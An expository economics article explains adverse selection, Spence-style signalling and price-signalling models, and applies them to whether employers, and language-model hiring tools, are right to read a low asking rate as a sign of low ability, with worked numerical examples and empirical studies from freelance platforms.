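# When a Low Asking Rate Is Read as a Sign of Low Ability: Signalling, Adverse Selection and Automated Hiring

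## What an asking rate is and what an employer cannot see

An asking rate is the wage, salary or fee that a worker states before an employer hires them. A low price attracts buyers in most markets, but in hiring it can also put them off, because an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability may take a low asking rate as a sign of low ability. Economists study whether that inference is sound as part of the economics of asymmetric information, which covers markets where one side knows more than the other. The basic theory dates from the 1970s, but the question now also applies to the software, including large language models, that employers use to score applicants.

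Suppose a company posts a six-month contract for a web developer at €400 a day. The job requires at least five years' experience and knowledge of a particular set of programming tools. Two freelancers apply. Both know the tools, and they have the same five years' experience and the same good ratings from earlier clients. One asks for €400 a day and the other for €300. The figures follow a brief written for *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), which tests how a language model scores applicants on Malt, a European freelance marketplace.

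Over about 125 working days, the cheaper freelancer would save the company €12,500. That may be a bargain, but the low rate may also be a warning. A developer who could get €400 elsewhere would presumably ask for it, so perhaps this one cannot, and perhaps earlier clients know why. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that a low rate may reflect weaker skills or a short freelance career, but that it may also come from a deliberate choice to price low or an urgent need for money. The company cannot tell from the two profiles which explanation applies.

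### The rate and the figures around it

Employers collect asking rates in several places. Many application forms have a box for expected salary, and some recruitment sites have candidates enter a figure in their profile before they have seen any particular job. On freelance platforms, the asking rate is part of the offer and is usually called a bid. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, describe how this works on Freelancer.com, one of the largest such platforms. An employer posts a job with a range of acceptable bids. Each interested worker replies with a short written proposal and a bid, which for a fixed-price job is the sum the employer must pay on completion.

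An asking rate can be low compared with the market rate, which is the usual pay for comparable work by workers with comparable visible qualifications, or with the posted budget, which is the amount the employer announces for the job. If a company posts €400 for work that normally pays €320, most bids below its budget will still be at or above the market rate, so they need no special explanation. The opening case is simplest if €400 is also the market rate, because €300 is then below both.

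The outside option is what the worker gets if this employer hires someone else, such as another contract, their current pay, or free time. The reservation wage is the lowest pay at which the worker would accept this job, and it depends heavily on the outside option. Workers usually ask for more than their reservation wage. A freelancer who would accept €250 a day might ask for €300 or €400, weighing better pay against a smaller chance of winning the contract. An employer who sees only a €300 bid cannot tell whether the freelancer has a reservation wage of €250 and has added €50, or has a reservation wage of €290 and has added €10.

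Employers want to know a worker's ability, but a profile may reveal little of it. Galdin and Silbert studied small coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 and estimated each worker's ability from the bid and the time spent on the application. They estimated that employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. Visible characteristics, such as reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. These estimates come from a model in which "ability" means only the part that a written proposal could convey. Still, $97 is a large difference on a job with a budget of at most $250, so an employer might hope to learn more about ability from the bid.

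### Adverse selection: the market for used cars

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the classic explanation of why a seller's willingness to accept a low price can be bad news for the buyer. It considers a market in which car owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not ("lemon" is American slang for a defective car). In its numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality. If buyers could see the quality of each car, every sale would therefore leave both sides better off.

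Buyers cannot see a car's quality, so all cars must sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners keep cars of quality above 1, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. A buyer values that average car at 0.75 and will not pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

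Economists call this adverse selection. The pool on offer gets worse because the better-informed side decides whether to take part at a given price. The market in the example collapses completely, but other markets need not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, gives the condition for a simpler market with two qualities. Good sellers leave when they value what they hold more than buyers value an average unit. For a worker, that valuation is the outside option. A very able developer will take a €400-a-day contract priced for the average developer if they can earn €350 elsewhere, but not if they can earn €450.

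An employer has a reason to suspect that a low asking rate means low ability. Anyone willing to work for €300 has a reservation wage of €300 or less. If better developers have better outside options, then people willing to work for €300 are on average weaker than those willing to work for €400.

Akerlof assumes that an owner's valuation rises with quality, but a developer's outside option can be poor for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a gap between contracts or an overdue rent payment. Akerlof's sellers also all face one price, which they can only accept or refuse, while freelancers name their own. A weak developer with a low reservation wage can therefore ask for €400 like everybody else. Adverse selection explains who would be willing to work for €300, but not why some people ask for €300 and others for €400, or what an employer can learn from the difference.

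### Spence's education model

Akerlof ended his article with institutions that help buyers cope with uncertain quality, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. He counted diplomas as a kind of certification for skilled labour. Three years later, Spence (1973) explained in *Job Market Signaling* how a diploma could certify ability even if its holder had learned nothing in earning it.

Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer learns what a worker can produce only some time after hiring, and until then has to judge by visible characteristics. Some of these, such as age, are beyond the applicant's control, and Spence called them indices. He used the word "signals" for characteristics that the applicant can change with time, money or effort. In the stricter sense used here, a signal is a visible choice that reveals hidden ability because only some types of worker benefit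 from making it.

His example has two groups of workers. The less able produce 1 and the more able produce 2. Workers can acquire any amount of schooling, y, which has no effect on what they produce. The cost of schooling, including effort and time as well as money, is y for the less able and y/2 for the more able. Employers can see schooling but not productivity. Suppose they believe that anyone with schooling of at least y* produces 2 and anyone with less produces 1, and pay accordingly.

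Each worker will then choose either no schooling or exactly y*. Schooling below y* has a cost but does not raise the wage, and going beyond y* does not raise it any further. Each group therefore only has to compare 0 with y*.

- A less able worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y* with it. Staying out of school is better if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- A more able worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y*/2 with it. Going to school is better if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

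Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore splits the groups. With y* at 1.5, the pay left after the cost of schooling looks like this:

| | No schooling | Schooling of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Less able worker | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| More able worker | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Only the more able workers enrol. Employers hire from both groups and see from their work that everyone with 1.5 units of schooling produces 2 and everyone without it produces 1, as they believed at the start. They have no reason to change the pay schedule, so the next round of workers faces the same choice and makes it the same way. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which workers of different ability make different choices, so their choices reveal their ability.

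Schooling can separate the two groups only if it costs the less able more. If it cost both groups y, the two conditions would become y* > 1 and y* < 1, and no requirement could satisfy both. Even a difference in costs may not be enough. Spence pointed out that if schooling came only in lumps of 1 or 3 units, one unit would not keep the less able out and three would be too expensive for the more able.

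In the model, a requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 and wastes more of the able workers' effort, yet both are stable. Sorting can also leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are less able and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average product of 1.5. Under the requirement in the table, the more able end up with 1.25 and the less able with 1.

The market also need not separate workers by ability. With the same half-and-half population and the same requirement of 1.5, suppose employers treat an applicant without schooling as an average draw and pay 1.5. A more able worker now gets 1.25 by going to school and 1.5 by not going. Nobody goes, workers without schooling do produce 1.5 on average, and experience again confirms the employers' belief. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which workers of different ability make the same choice and employers learn nothing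 about ability from it. The same workers with the same costs can end up in either outcome, depending on what employers believed at the start.

In the pooling case, employers also hold a belief about educated applicants that they never test, because no educated applicants turn up. Spence thought this mattered more widely, because employers' beliefs can drive some people out of a market altogether, and employers then gain no experience that could correct those beliefs. An employer who turns down every applicant with a low asking rate is in much the same position.

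### From schooling to asking rates

In Spence's model, education is the signal and the wage is the employer's response to it. Workers never name a wage. Schooling also takes years, whereas typing "400" takes no more effort than typing "300". The model therefore can't be applied directly to the two freelancers by putting the €400 rate in place of the diploma.

A high asking rate can signal ability only if something else deters weak developers from asking for it more than strong ones. The obvious candidate is the risk of losing the contract by asking too much. That risk might deter weak developers more because strong developers have more to fall back on, or because the client will find out at interview who is good, so that a weak developer who asks for €400 seldom gets it. Economists have made such arguments precise in models where price itself is the signal. Spence's result applies to asking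 rates only if some argument of this kind holds. If one does, the €300 freelancer is in the position of Spence's worker without schooling. The bid counts against the freelancer only because a better developer would have found it worthwhile to ask for more, even though nobody bids €300 in order to look unskilled.

The written proposal in freelance hiring is a signal much closer to Spence's original. Galdin and Silbert scored proposals on Freelancer.com by how closely they fitted the job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the post and writing a reply. Even so, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26. Better proposals took more time, and workers who took more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Language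 models then let workers produce tailored writing with almost no effort. In postings from late March 2024 onward, the equivalent cut in the bid was about $15, and the quality of a proposal no longer predicted how the job would turn out. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, likewise found that AI writing tools made cover letters less informative to employers, though they found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. Employers who can no longer learn much from the writing must judge workers on fewer things, including the bid.

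Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides want the same thing. If a developer hates commuting and a client needs someone on site, both gain when the developer says so. Spence (2001) observed in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* that communication is fairly simple when interests align, but that in markets with hidden quality they usually align only imperfectly. Every developer wants to be thought excellent, so a client learns very little from the claim "I am an excellent developer".

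Asking rates fall on both sides of this line. A fixed-price bid on Freelancer.com sets what the worker will earn, so a worker who bids low gives up money. The figure in an "expected salary" box is usually not binding, and both sides may treat it as an opening position. The "indicative rate" on a Malt profile seems to be somewhere in between. The same number may therefore mean different things in these three places.

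The informed side signals, but the uninformed side can also act to learn what it cannot see. Economists call this screening, a narrower sense of the word than sifting through applications. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2001) gives Stiglitz's example of insurers who cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. These insurers offer a choice between a higher premium and a lower premium with a larger deductible, the part of any loss that customers bear themselves. Safe customers take the larger deductible because they expect to pay it less often. A client hiring a developer could similarly offer a choice between a flat €400 a day and a lower day rate with a generous bonus for software that passes its tests. Developers who expect to pass will tend to choose the bonus. The client learns more from this choice than from an asking rate, because the terms make it expensive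 for a weak developer to choose the bonus.

### Information, behaviour and judgement

"Is a low rate a bad sign?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

To test whether workers' asking rates reflect their ability, one would compare workers with similar profiles and see whether those who ask for less do worse work. Galdin and Silbert come close to this test, estimating a correlation of 0.19 between a worker's ability and the worker's cost of doing the job. More able workers tended to have higher costs, as an employer suspicious of low rates would expect. But cost accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ability, and a worker's bid is not the same as their cost.

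Employers may treat a low bid as a sign of low ability whether or not they have good reason to. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a lowest bidder won 24% of the jobs that employers awarded before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards. Employers therefore passed over the cheapest offer most of the time, but this doesn't show that they distrusted low bids, because they could also see proposals and reputations. The average number of applicants per job also rose from 29 to 63 between the two periods, which would reduce any one bidder's chances. With 29 applicants for an average job, winning 24% of the time suggests that a low bid helped. Galdin and Silbert's estimates of ability can't show whether employers distrust low bids either, because they assume in their model that employers draw no conclusions about ability from bids. The assumption made the estimation easier, and they also defend it by arguing that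 employers facing bidders from all over the world can hardly know what a given bid means for each of them. Detecting a low-rate penalty, a fall in an applicant's score or hiring chance caused by the lower rate itself, requires changing the rate and leaving everything else in the application the same.

Employers could be wrong to reject developers for asking a low rate if the rate carries no information about ability. They could also be wrong if it does, because a client may correctly believe that developers who ask for €300 a day are weaker on average than those who ask for €400, and still lose money by turning them away if the difference in their work is worth less than €100 a day.

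## Weighing the discount against the ability it may reveal

An employer who turns down the €300 developer gives up a sure saving of €100 a day to avoid possibly worse work. Economists have a well-known argument for doing this. They first used it to explain why employers with far more applicants than jobs often leave pay unchanged, which looks odd in the textbook account of wages.

### Why a queue of applicants need not bring pay down

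In the textbook account, unemployed people offer to work for less, and wages fall until there are as many jobs as people who want them. *Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages* (Weiss, 1980) showed how this process can fail. The model's two critical assumptions are that more able workers have higher reservation wages (Weiss calls them acceptance wages) and that pay is not proportional to what each worker produces.

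*The Causes and Consequences of The Dependence of Quality on Price* (Stiglitz, 1987) illustrates the argument with two groups of workers. Suppose half of all possible applicants are worth $12 an hour to a firm and would work for $10 or more. The other half are worth $36 an hour and would work for $16 or more, because they have better outside options. The firm cannot tell them apart, so it offers everyone the same wage.

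- At $10 an hour, only the less able apply. The firm gains $2 an hour on each person it hires.
- At $13, still only the less able apply, and the firm loses $1 an hour on each.
- At $16, everyone applies. The average hire is worth $24, so the firm gains $8 an hour.
- Above $16, the same people apply and the firm just pays them more.

The firm does best at $16. If it has 50 jobs and 200 people apply, it turns away 150, many of whom wanted the job at that wage. It could fill all 50 jobs at $10, but only with the less able workers, and it would gain $2 an hour on each instead of $8. So it keeps the wage at $16, even though more people apply than it can hire.

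Suppose a rejected applicant offers to work for $13. Nobody in the more able group would accept $13, so the firm concludes that this applicant is worth $12 and says no. An offer to work for $10 would be worth taking if the firm had nobody else, but hiring another random applicant from the queue at $16 is worth four times as much to it. Because more able applicants won't go lower, anyone who does reveals that they are less able. Weiss therefore concludes that rejected applicants cannot improve their chances by offering to work for less, which is the result that matters most for asking rates.

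Weiss opens with a story from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory in California. In 1975 its managers announced plans to lay off 10% of the workforce. The workers voted to take a 10% pay cut instead, but the managers refused on the grounds that "the best workers would quit." The story shows that managers can believe the first half of the argument, that lower pay drives away able workers, but not that they were right. The proposed cut also applied to everyone, and an employer who feared such a cut might still be happy to hire one good person who asked for less.

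The assumption that the firm pays a fixed hourly wage also matters. If it could pay each worker in proportion to output, it would have little reason to fear hiring a weak one, since weak work would cost it less. The $13 applicant is a risk because the firm must pay $13 for an hour that may turn out to be worth $12.

Employers may draw a similar conclusion from the way a worker lost their last job. When a firm chooses whom to lay off, other employers can infer that it kept the people it thought best. When a plant closes, everyone loses their job, so employers learn much less about any one worker. Gibbons and Katz (1991), in *Layoffs and Lemons*, compared the two groups in American survey data from 1984 and 1986. They concentrated on white-collar workers, because union agreements often require firms to lay off blue-collar workers by seniority. Laid-off white-collar workers lost 5.5 percentage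 points more of their pay in their next job than similar workers whose plant had closed, although the two groups had earned about the same before. Laid-off workers also stayed unemployed about 25% longer, but Gibbons and Katz attribute only part of that to the bad impression a layoff makes.

In this case, employers mostly responded to the bad news about laid-off workers by hiring them at lower wages. An employer facing a low asking rate has already been offered the lower price, and has to work out whether it is low enough.

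### The dollar-for-dollar rule

Take two applicants who look the same on paper, and suppose the employer will pay whichever one it hires the rate that person asked for. Write V(r) for the value the employer should expect from an applicant who asks for r. The employer's expected gain is V(r) − r. If the other applicant asks for d dollars less, the gain from hiring that one is V(r − d) − (r − d). The more expensive applicant is the better choice only if

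V(r) − V(r − d) > d.

In words, the employer should reject the cheaper worker only if expected value falls by more than one dollar for each dollar of discount.

Suppose three applicants ask for $12, $16 and $20 an hour. The table shows the gain from hiring each one under two assumptions about what an hour of their work is worth.

| Asking rate | Value, if ability varies a lot | Gain | Value, if ability varies a little | Gain |
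|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $10 | −$2 | $28 | $16 |
| $16 | $30 | $14 | $30 | $14 |
| $20 | $50 | $30 | $32 | $12 |

The cheapest applicant is the least able in both cases. When the values are $10, $30 and $50, each dollar of discount costs the employer $5 of value, and hiring the $12 applicant loses money. When the values are $28, $30 and $32, each dollar of discount costs only 50 cents of value, and the $12 applicant is the best hire. An employer who rejects the $12 applicant just because cheaper applicants tend to be weaker therefore makes a mistake in the second case.

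Value has to include every benefit and burden of the hire apart from pay. A weak developer may need supervision, or may write code that others have to repair, and an hour of their time can then be worth less than nothing. Jobs where mistakes are expensive are more likely to look like the left half of the table. The right half is more plausible for a small task that the client can check in five minutes and hand to somebody else.

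In Stiglitz's slightly different version of the comparison, firms look at the cost of each effective unit of labour, which is the wage divided by what the worker produces. They refuse people who offer to work for less only if those people are "sufficiently less productive". Raising the wage by 10% lowers this cost if productivity rises by more than 10%. Many of the article's results depend on this happening over some range of wages.

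The two measures can rank workers differently. Suppose one worker asks for $10 an hour and produces $20 of work, while another asks for $20 and produces $35. A client with one contract to fill gains $10 an hour from the first and $15 from the second, so it should hire the second. A firm with a large amount of work that it can divide freely would do better to hire two of the cheaper workers, who together cost $20 and produce $40. Dividing the wage by output therefore suits that firm, while the dollar-for-dollar rule suits an employer choosing one person for one job, as employers looking at a shortlist usually are.

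### How much an asking rate reveals

Employers rarely know the true values. They have a set of asking rates, and they need to decide how far to lower their estimate of a worker's ability for each dollar the worker takes off. A simple model of where asking rates come from helps with this:

ask = constant + b × ability + other causes.

Ability here means the dollar value to the employer of an hour of the worker's time, beyond what the profile already shows. b is the amount a worker adds to the asking rate for each extra dollar of ability. The other causes are everything that affects the rate but is unrelated to ability.

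The employer has to work backwards from the rate to the ability. The best straight-line estimate has a slope equal to the covariance of ability and the asking rate (how far they move together) divided by the variance of the asking rate (how widely it is spread). That gives

slope = b·Var(ability) / (b²·Var(ability) + Var(other causes)).

The slope equals 1/b multiplied by the share of the variation in asking rates that comes from ability. Under the dollar-for-dollar rule, a slope above 1 means the employer loses more than it saves by hiring the cheaper worker.

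Let b be 0.5 and the standard deviation of ability be $10. Suppose the average applicant is worth $30 an hour and asks for $16, so hiring them brings a gain of $14 an hour.

| Standard deviation of other causes | Share of variation due to ability | Slope | Expected value at $12 | Gain at $12 | Gain at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 2 | $22.00 | $10.00 | $18.00 |
| $5 | 50% | 1 | $26.00 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
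| $10 | 20% | 0.4 | $28.40 | $16.40 | $11.60 |

When only ability affects the asking rate, the rate measures ability perfectly. Workers add only 50 cents to their rate for each extra dollar of ability, so a rate that is $4 lower means ability that is $8 lower. The employer loses $2 of ability for each $1 it saves, so it should hire the applicant with the highest rate.

With other causes at $5, ability accounts for only half of the variation in rates, so the employer should attribute half of any discount to ability and half to other causes. The slope falls to 1, so the value the employer expects to lose equals what it saves, and it has no reason to prefer any of the three applicants.

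With other causes at $10, only a fifth of the variation comes from ability. The applicant who asks for $12 is probably below average by only $1.60 an hour, and the employer saves $4, so this applicant is now the best hire. An employer who follows the rule can infer lower ability from a low asking rate and still offer the applicant the job.

An employer will seldom know b, but can sometimes decide without it. Rearranging the formula shows that the slope exceeds 1 only if b(1 − b)·Var(ability) is greater than Var(other causes). Since b(1 − b) is never more than a quarter, a low rate can justify turning someone down only if the standard deviation of hidden ability is more than twice that of the other causes. If b is 1 or more, a low rate never justifies this, because better workers then charge for all of their extra value.

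All of this assumes a linear relationship, which works reasonably well for moderate discounts but poorly for extreme ones. Someone who offers to build an online shop for a tenth of the posted budget may not have read the post.

An employer learns less about ability from a low rate when the worker has a record. Suppose that among applicants who pass a demanding work test, the standard deviation of ability is $5 instead of $10. The standard deviation from other causes stays at $5, and b stays at 0.5. The slope is then 12.5/31.25, or 0.4, down from 1 before the test. A proven worker who takes $4 off the rate is probably worth about $1.60 less than other proven workers, so the employer comes out $2.40 ahead. The more an employer knows about someone's ability, the more likely it is that a low rate has some other explanation, so a low rate should be less worrying when the worker is known to be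 good. If the employer knew the ability exactly, the slope would be zero and the employer would save the whole discount.

This only works if the record narrows down how able the worker is. A coding test doesn't measure whether somebody will meet a deadline. Ratings may not help much either, because reputation and other visible characteristics predicted little of the ability conveyed by proposals on Freelancer.com.

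The estimates for that platform also indicate the size of the slope in practice. Galdin and Silbert put the standard deviation of workers' ability, measured by what employers would pay for it, at $52.16, and the standard deviation of their costs at $73.81. A worker's cost is the least they would accept for the job, so it corresponds to the reservation wage. With the correlation of 0.19, these figures imply a slope of about 0.14. A worker whose cost is $10 lower is therefore worth about $1.40 less on average, which is far too little to cancel the saving.

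That figure applies to costs, but employers see bids. If abler workers add a larger margin to their costs because they expect to win anyway, bids could reveal more about ability than costs do. But the slope would have to be about seven times as large before a low bid became a reason to reject the worker.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen on the platform if written proposals stopped carrying any information, so that workers competed mainly on price. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers still ended up very slightly better off, because the average winning bid fell from about $108 to about $103, which made up for the weaker hires. Galdin and Silbert assumed that employers do not judge ability by the bid, but the simulation is still a good example of a market in which cheaper workers are weaker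 and employers lose nothing by hiring them.

An experiment on another online labour market points in the same direction. Horton (2025), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to firms posting jobs. Fewer of these firms hired anyone, and those that did moved towards more productive workers. Without the minimum, then, some firms had been choosing cheaper, less productive workers, presumably because they thought the saving was worth it. They may have judged productivity from past work and ratings, so the experiment does not show that a low rate reveals anything about ability that employers could not already see.

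### Other reasons for asking less

The size of the "other causes" determines whether a low rate is a warning or a bargain. Five of these causes are likely to be common.

- Some workers don't know what the job usually pays. Stiglitz gives the example of someone newly arrived in the United States who will work for 50 cents an hour, which may say more about their limited chance to search for work than about their ability.
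- Some need money quickly and prefer a certain €300 to a chance of €400.
- Some live where the cost of living is low and local jobs pay little.
- Some want something else from the job, such as hours that fit around a child's school day. Stiglitz notes that employers should allow for this when a job has unusually attractive features apart from pay.
- Some bargain weakly. They dislike negotiating, or expect a refusal, and so ask for little more than their reservation wage.

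Workers may also set a low price deliberately, for instance to win their first reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more than a quarter of the workers in their data had negative costs, meaning they would have paid to get the job. They attribute this almost entirely to the future value of having been hired.

*The International Price of Remote Work*, a study of a large online job platform, found that the worker's country accounts for almost a third of the variance in remote wages, even though the workers compete for the same jobs. Wages are linked to the income of the country a worker lives in, and differences in workers' visible characteristics or occupations do not explain the link. Wage histories suggest that conditions in workers' local labour markets are part of the reason. Remote workers in India earn on average a third of what those in the United States do, according to a column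 about the research on the economics site VoxEU.

On Freelancer.com, by contrast, Galdin and Silbert found that region, reputation and speed of response together explained only about 2% of the variation in workers' costs. They looked at small coding jobs within a narrow range of budgets and sorted countries into four broad groups, which may account for some of the difference. An employer would need to know which pattern holds on the platform it uses.

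Causes like these can make a belief about low rates correct on average but wrong for a whole group. Suppose half of the applicants live in an expensive city and half in a cheap one. Ability has the same distribution in both cities, with an average value of $30 an hour and a standard deviation of $10, and b is again 0.5. Because living costs differ, the average applicant asks for $18 in the expensive city and $14 in the cheap one. There are no other causes.

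An employer who ignores location and fits one line to all the applicants gets a slope of about 1.7. The employer's estimates are right on average over the whole pool, but they value the average applicant from the cheap city at $26.55 and the average applicant from the expensive city at $33.45, when both are worth $30. Choosing between these two, the employer expects to gain $12.55 from the first and $15.45 from the second, so it hires the second. It actually gains $12, and would have gained $16 by hiring the first.

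More experience of the same kind won't necessarily correct this employer's mistake, because it will find that, across all its applicants, people who ask for less do tend to be weaker. To correct it, the employer has to compare each rate with what similar people in the same place usually ask. It will make the same mistake about women wherever they ask for less than equally able men.

### When ability does not raise the outside option

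The argument so far assumes that b is positive, which is also the central assumption of the model of job queues. This assumption has some experimental support. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested it during a recruitment drive for 350 community development agents in Mexico. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, they randomly chose 65 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos and 41 to advertise 3,750 pesos. Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test. They had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs, so the higher wage seems to have attracted people with better outside options.

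This supports the direction of the effect but does not establish its size. The programme had to offer a third more pay to get that improvement in test scores, and the researchers did not study how well the applicants later did the job. The results therefore don't show whether any improvement in the work was worth more than the extra 1,250 pesos a month.

The value of b could also plausibly be negative. People who care about a job may accept less pay for it and do it better, in which case a low asking rate would be a good sign. The Mexican experiment was a fair test of this, since one might expect the effect in public service, but Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign of it. Applicants at the higher-paying sites also scored slightly higher on motivation for public service, by 0.09 standard deviations.

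Ability may have almost no effect on the outside option in other settings, such as a job that needs skills other employers do not want. A developer who spent two years maintaining a company's ageing stock-control system may be worth a great deal to that company but no more than anyone else to another firm. Stiglitz accepts that if a worker's productivity is entirely specific to one firm, a refusal by another firm reveals nothing. Gibbons and Katz say much the same about layoffs, arguing that if productivity depends on how well a worker fits a particular employer, a layoff by one employer is not a bad sign for the next.

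Another is a place where the alternatives pay everyone the same. If the only other work in town is in a warehouse with a fixed hourly wage, an excellent programmer and a poor one can both fall back on that wage, so they might have the same reservation wage for a remote contract.

The link can also fail when other employers know as little about the worker's ability as this one does. Stiglitz argues that willingness to work for very little is informative if other firms have been sorting workers, keeping the productive ones and letting the rest go or paying them less. The inference requires ability that this employer cannot see but that someone else can see and will pay for, or that the worker can turn into income alone, for example by running a business. A developer with ten years of clients has had many chances to turn skill into better offers, so a low rate from that developer is stronger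 evidence of low ability, unless the employer can check the record itself. Nobody has yet seen the work of someone applying for a first contract, and the best and worst beginners may have similar alternative offers.

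## Working out whether able workers would ask for more or for less

So far b, the amount a worker adds to the asking rate for each extra dollar of ability, has been a fixed number. But workers choose their rates knowing that clients will draw conclusions from them. If clients believe that good developers charge €400 a day, a developer who would work for €300 has a reason to ask for €400. So b depends partly on what clients believe, and it could be positive or negative.

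Economists studied this problem mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s, and mostly for products. In their models, a firm launches a product that buyers can't judge until they have used it, and chooses a high or low price. In some, the high price convinces buyers that the product is good, and in others the low price does. For asking rates, the answer depends on whether asking for a lot or asking for a little would hurt weak workers more than it would hurt able ones. Spence's model of schooling depends on the same kind of comparison.

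### Able workers who can afford a refusal

A seller who raises the price loses some customers. Bagwell and Riordan (1991), in *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality*, showed how this can make a high price a sign of quality. Suppose two wines both sell for $10 a bottle, but the ordinary one costs $2 to make and the better one costs $7. Each lost sale costs the maker of the ordinary wine $8 in profit and the maker of the better wine only $3. The maker of the better wine can therefore raise the price to a level the other maker would rather not match. The argument requires that better quality costs more to produce and that some buyers cannot yet judge the product. As more buyers learn which wine is better, its maker has less need to signal quality and the price falls.

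*Look How Little I'm Advertising!* (Bagwell and Overgaard, 2005) applies the same reasoning to advertising. Losing customers hurts a firm with a good new product less than a firm with a poor one, so the firm with the good product may also advertise less.

A worker's cost of taking a job is the outside option they give up, so Bagwell and Riordan's condition becomes the familiar assumption that abler workers have better outside options. These workers lose less if they are refused, so they can risk asking for more.

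Suppose a client has one small job to fill. Less able workers could earn $10 elsewhere in the same time, and their work is worth $25 to the client. More able workers could earn $24 elsewhere, and their work is worth $45. The client cannot tell the two groups apart. It could instead hire a contractor it knows and gain $5, so it will hire a stranger only if it expects to gain at least that much.

The client believes that a worker who asks for $40 is more able and that anyone who asks for less is less able. It therefore expects to gain 25 − 20 = $5 from a worker who asks for $20, and 45 − 40 = $5 from one who asks for $40. The contractor also offers a gain of $5, so the client does equally well whether it accepts or rejects either worker. Suppose it accepts everyone who asks for $20, and accepts a worker who asks for $40 with probability h.

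- A less able worker gets $20 by asking for $20. Asking for $40 brings 40h + 10(1 − h) = 10 + 30h on average. The lower rate is at least as good if 10 + 30h ≤ 20, which means h ≤ 1/3.
- A more able worker would not do the job for $20, because $24 is available elsewhere. Asking for $40 brings 40h + 24(1 − h) = 24 + 16h, which is better than $24 for any h above zero.

If the client accepts some of the workers who ask for $40, but no more than a third, the two groups make different choices and the client is right to read a low asking rate as a sign of low ability. The refusals serve the same purpose as schooling in Spence's model, and they are wasteful in the same way. Each time the client turns away a more able worker, it gives up $45 of work and falls back on a gain of $5, while the worker earns $24 instead. Together they are $16 worse off than if the client had hired the worker.

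The example has the same structure as the case Ellingsen (1997) analysed in *Price Signals Quality*, in which a single buyer wants exactly one unit. Ellingsen showed that price can separate good sellers from bad ones in this case, which economists had widely believed was impossible. The paper also showed that some high-quality goods then sell even when average quality is low.

Under the dollar-for-dollar rule, the slope in this example is exactly 1, because a rate that is $20 lower goes with work that is worth $20 less. It has to be 1, because if the client gained more from workers who ask for $40, it would accept all of them, and the less able would start asking for $40 too. If it gained less, it would accept none of them. So when refusals keep weak workers from asking for more, the client can infer lower ability from a low rate and still have nothing to gain by preferring the expensive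 worker.

The more able worker's outside option need not be as high as $24. With an outside option of $15, asking for $40 is better if 15 + 25h > 20, which means h > 1/5. Any h between 1/5 and 1/3 then separates the two groups. This range narrows as the outside options get closer, and it disappears if both are $10, because everyone then compares $20 with 10 + 30h and both groups prefer the same rate. At h = 1/3 everyone is indifferent between the two rates, so the groups would differ only by coincidence.

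*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Screening Device* applies this logic to a whole labour market. More productive workers are more willing to risk unemployment, so firms can attract them with jobs that pay high wages but have long queues of applicants. The resulting unemployment is generally inefficient, even allowing for what employers cannot observe.

Baye and Harbaugh (2021) point out in *Good, Better, Best* that if only a high price keeps a poor seller from imitating a good one, the poor seller must make the larger profit, so nobody has a reason to produce good quality. In the example with h at 1/3, a less able worker gains $10 over the outside option and a more able worker only about $5.33, so a platform that worked this way would be worth more to less able workers.

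Baye and Harbaugh show that a seller of two products can often avoid the problem if buyers see both prices. For example, an agency might list junior developers at €300 and senior developers at €400. If fewer clients buy the senior service than the junior one, the agency has no reason to pass juniors off as seniors and seniors as juniors, because it would then sell more hours of the developers who cost it most, and at the lower rate. A freelancer with a single rate gives clients no second price to compare it with.

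### Clients who can tell the difference

A weak worker may also hesitate to ask for a lot because some clients will notice the weakness. *Prices as Signals of Product Quality* (Wolinsky, 1983) models firms that choose what quality to produce, when better quality costs more and consumers get some information about it. As Baye and Harbaugh summarise the model, some buyers know the quality and others don't, and the more buyers know, the less a good firm has to raise its price to signal its quality. A firm that charges a high price for poor goods loses the informed buyers, which protects the uninformed ones.

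In hiring, a test or an interview can take the place of the informed buyer. In the case where both groups have an outside option of $10, suppose the client tests each worker who asks for $40 with probability q and rejects only those who fail. The test reveals ability, so a more able worker always gets the $40. A less able worker gets 10q + 40(1 − q) = 40 − 30q on average, which is less than $20 if q is above 2/3. With enough testing, a high rate can be a sign of ability even when able workers have no better outside option than less able ones.

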